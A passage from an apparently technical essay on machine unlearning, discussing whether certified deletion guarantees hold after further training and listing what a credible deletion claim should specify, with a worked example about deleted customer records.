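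Whether the guarantee covers training after a deletion depends on which model someone continues to train. In the main algorithms, the owner publishes a noised copy but continues training from an internal model without noise, which may still contain information about deleted tasks. Someone who downloads one published copy and trains it further has the full post-processing guarantee. The owner's later releases each meet the definition because they get fresh noise, but the definition only considers one release at a time, so Chourasia and Shah's warning about collecting many releases applies. The full correction method also keeps records of tasks it has already deleted, which are another hidden state.

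An appendix describes a stronger version, in which the owner discards the internal model and continues from the noised one. By post-processing, the guarantee then covers later tasks until the next deletion, with a noised retrained model as the reference. However, noise from one deletion becomes part of the error that the next one must hide, and the proved bound contains an extra factor for each deletion. For a classifier of this size, with the earlier $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, 30 tasks and 95% confidence, that factor is about 26 million. Much of this comes from a loose estimate of the noise, but even the noise's typical length is about 6,300 times the original bound. The stronger version therefore shows that a certificate can cover later training, but it is not yet practical for a network with this many weights.

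The theory also doesn't cover replay buffers or methods that protect the weights most important to earlier tasks, though many continual-learning systems depend on one or the other. Hu, Duan and Zhang name both as future work.

### What a deletion claim should specify

Anyone who claims that a model has forgotten something should say what later training the claim covers. They should describe the new data, including whether they may contain retained examples or restate deleted content, and any saved material the owner will reuse. "Ordinary fine-tuning" is too vague, because harmless datasets differ greatly in how much forgotten knowledge they bring back.

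A claim of forgetting based on experiments needs a limit on how long training continues, for a stated optimizer and learning rate, because leakage can keep growing as training continues. A certificate needs no such limit, but its owner should state $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the assumptions behind the bound and whether the guarantee covers all later releases together.

The claim should also specify the reference model. This could be a model retrained from scratch, or one that restarts from a pretrained network and repeats only the fine-tuning. The second cannot support a claim about anything in the pretraining data. The claim should state whether the reference went through the same training stages in the same order, and whether it received the same noise.

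Finally, the measure should include the format of the test and both models' scores before and after the later training, not just the leakage.

For a model that has had 500 customer records deleted and is then trained on new support conversations containing none of them, a claim that meets these requirements could be that, after at most 1,000 steps of AdamW at a given learning rate, the model reproduces at most five more of the records than a model retrained without them and then given the same further training. The claim would also include how many of the records each model reproduced at release. An auditor with both models could check it, and an owner planning 10,000 steps would know that it did not apply.
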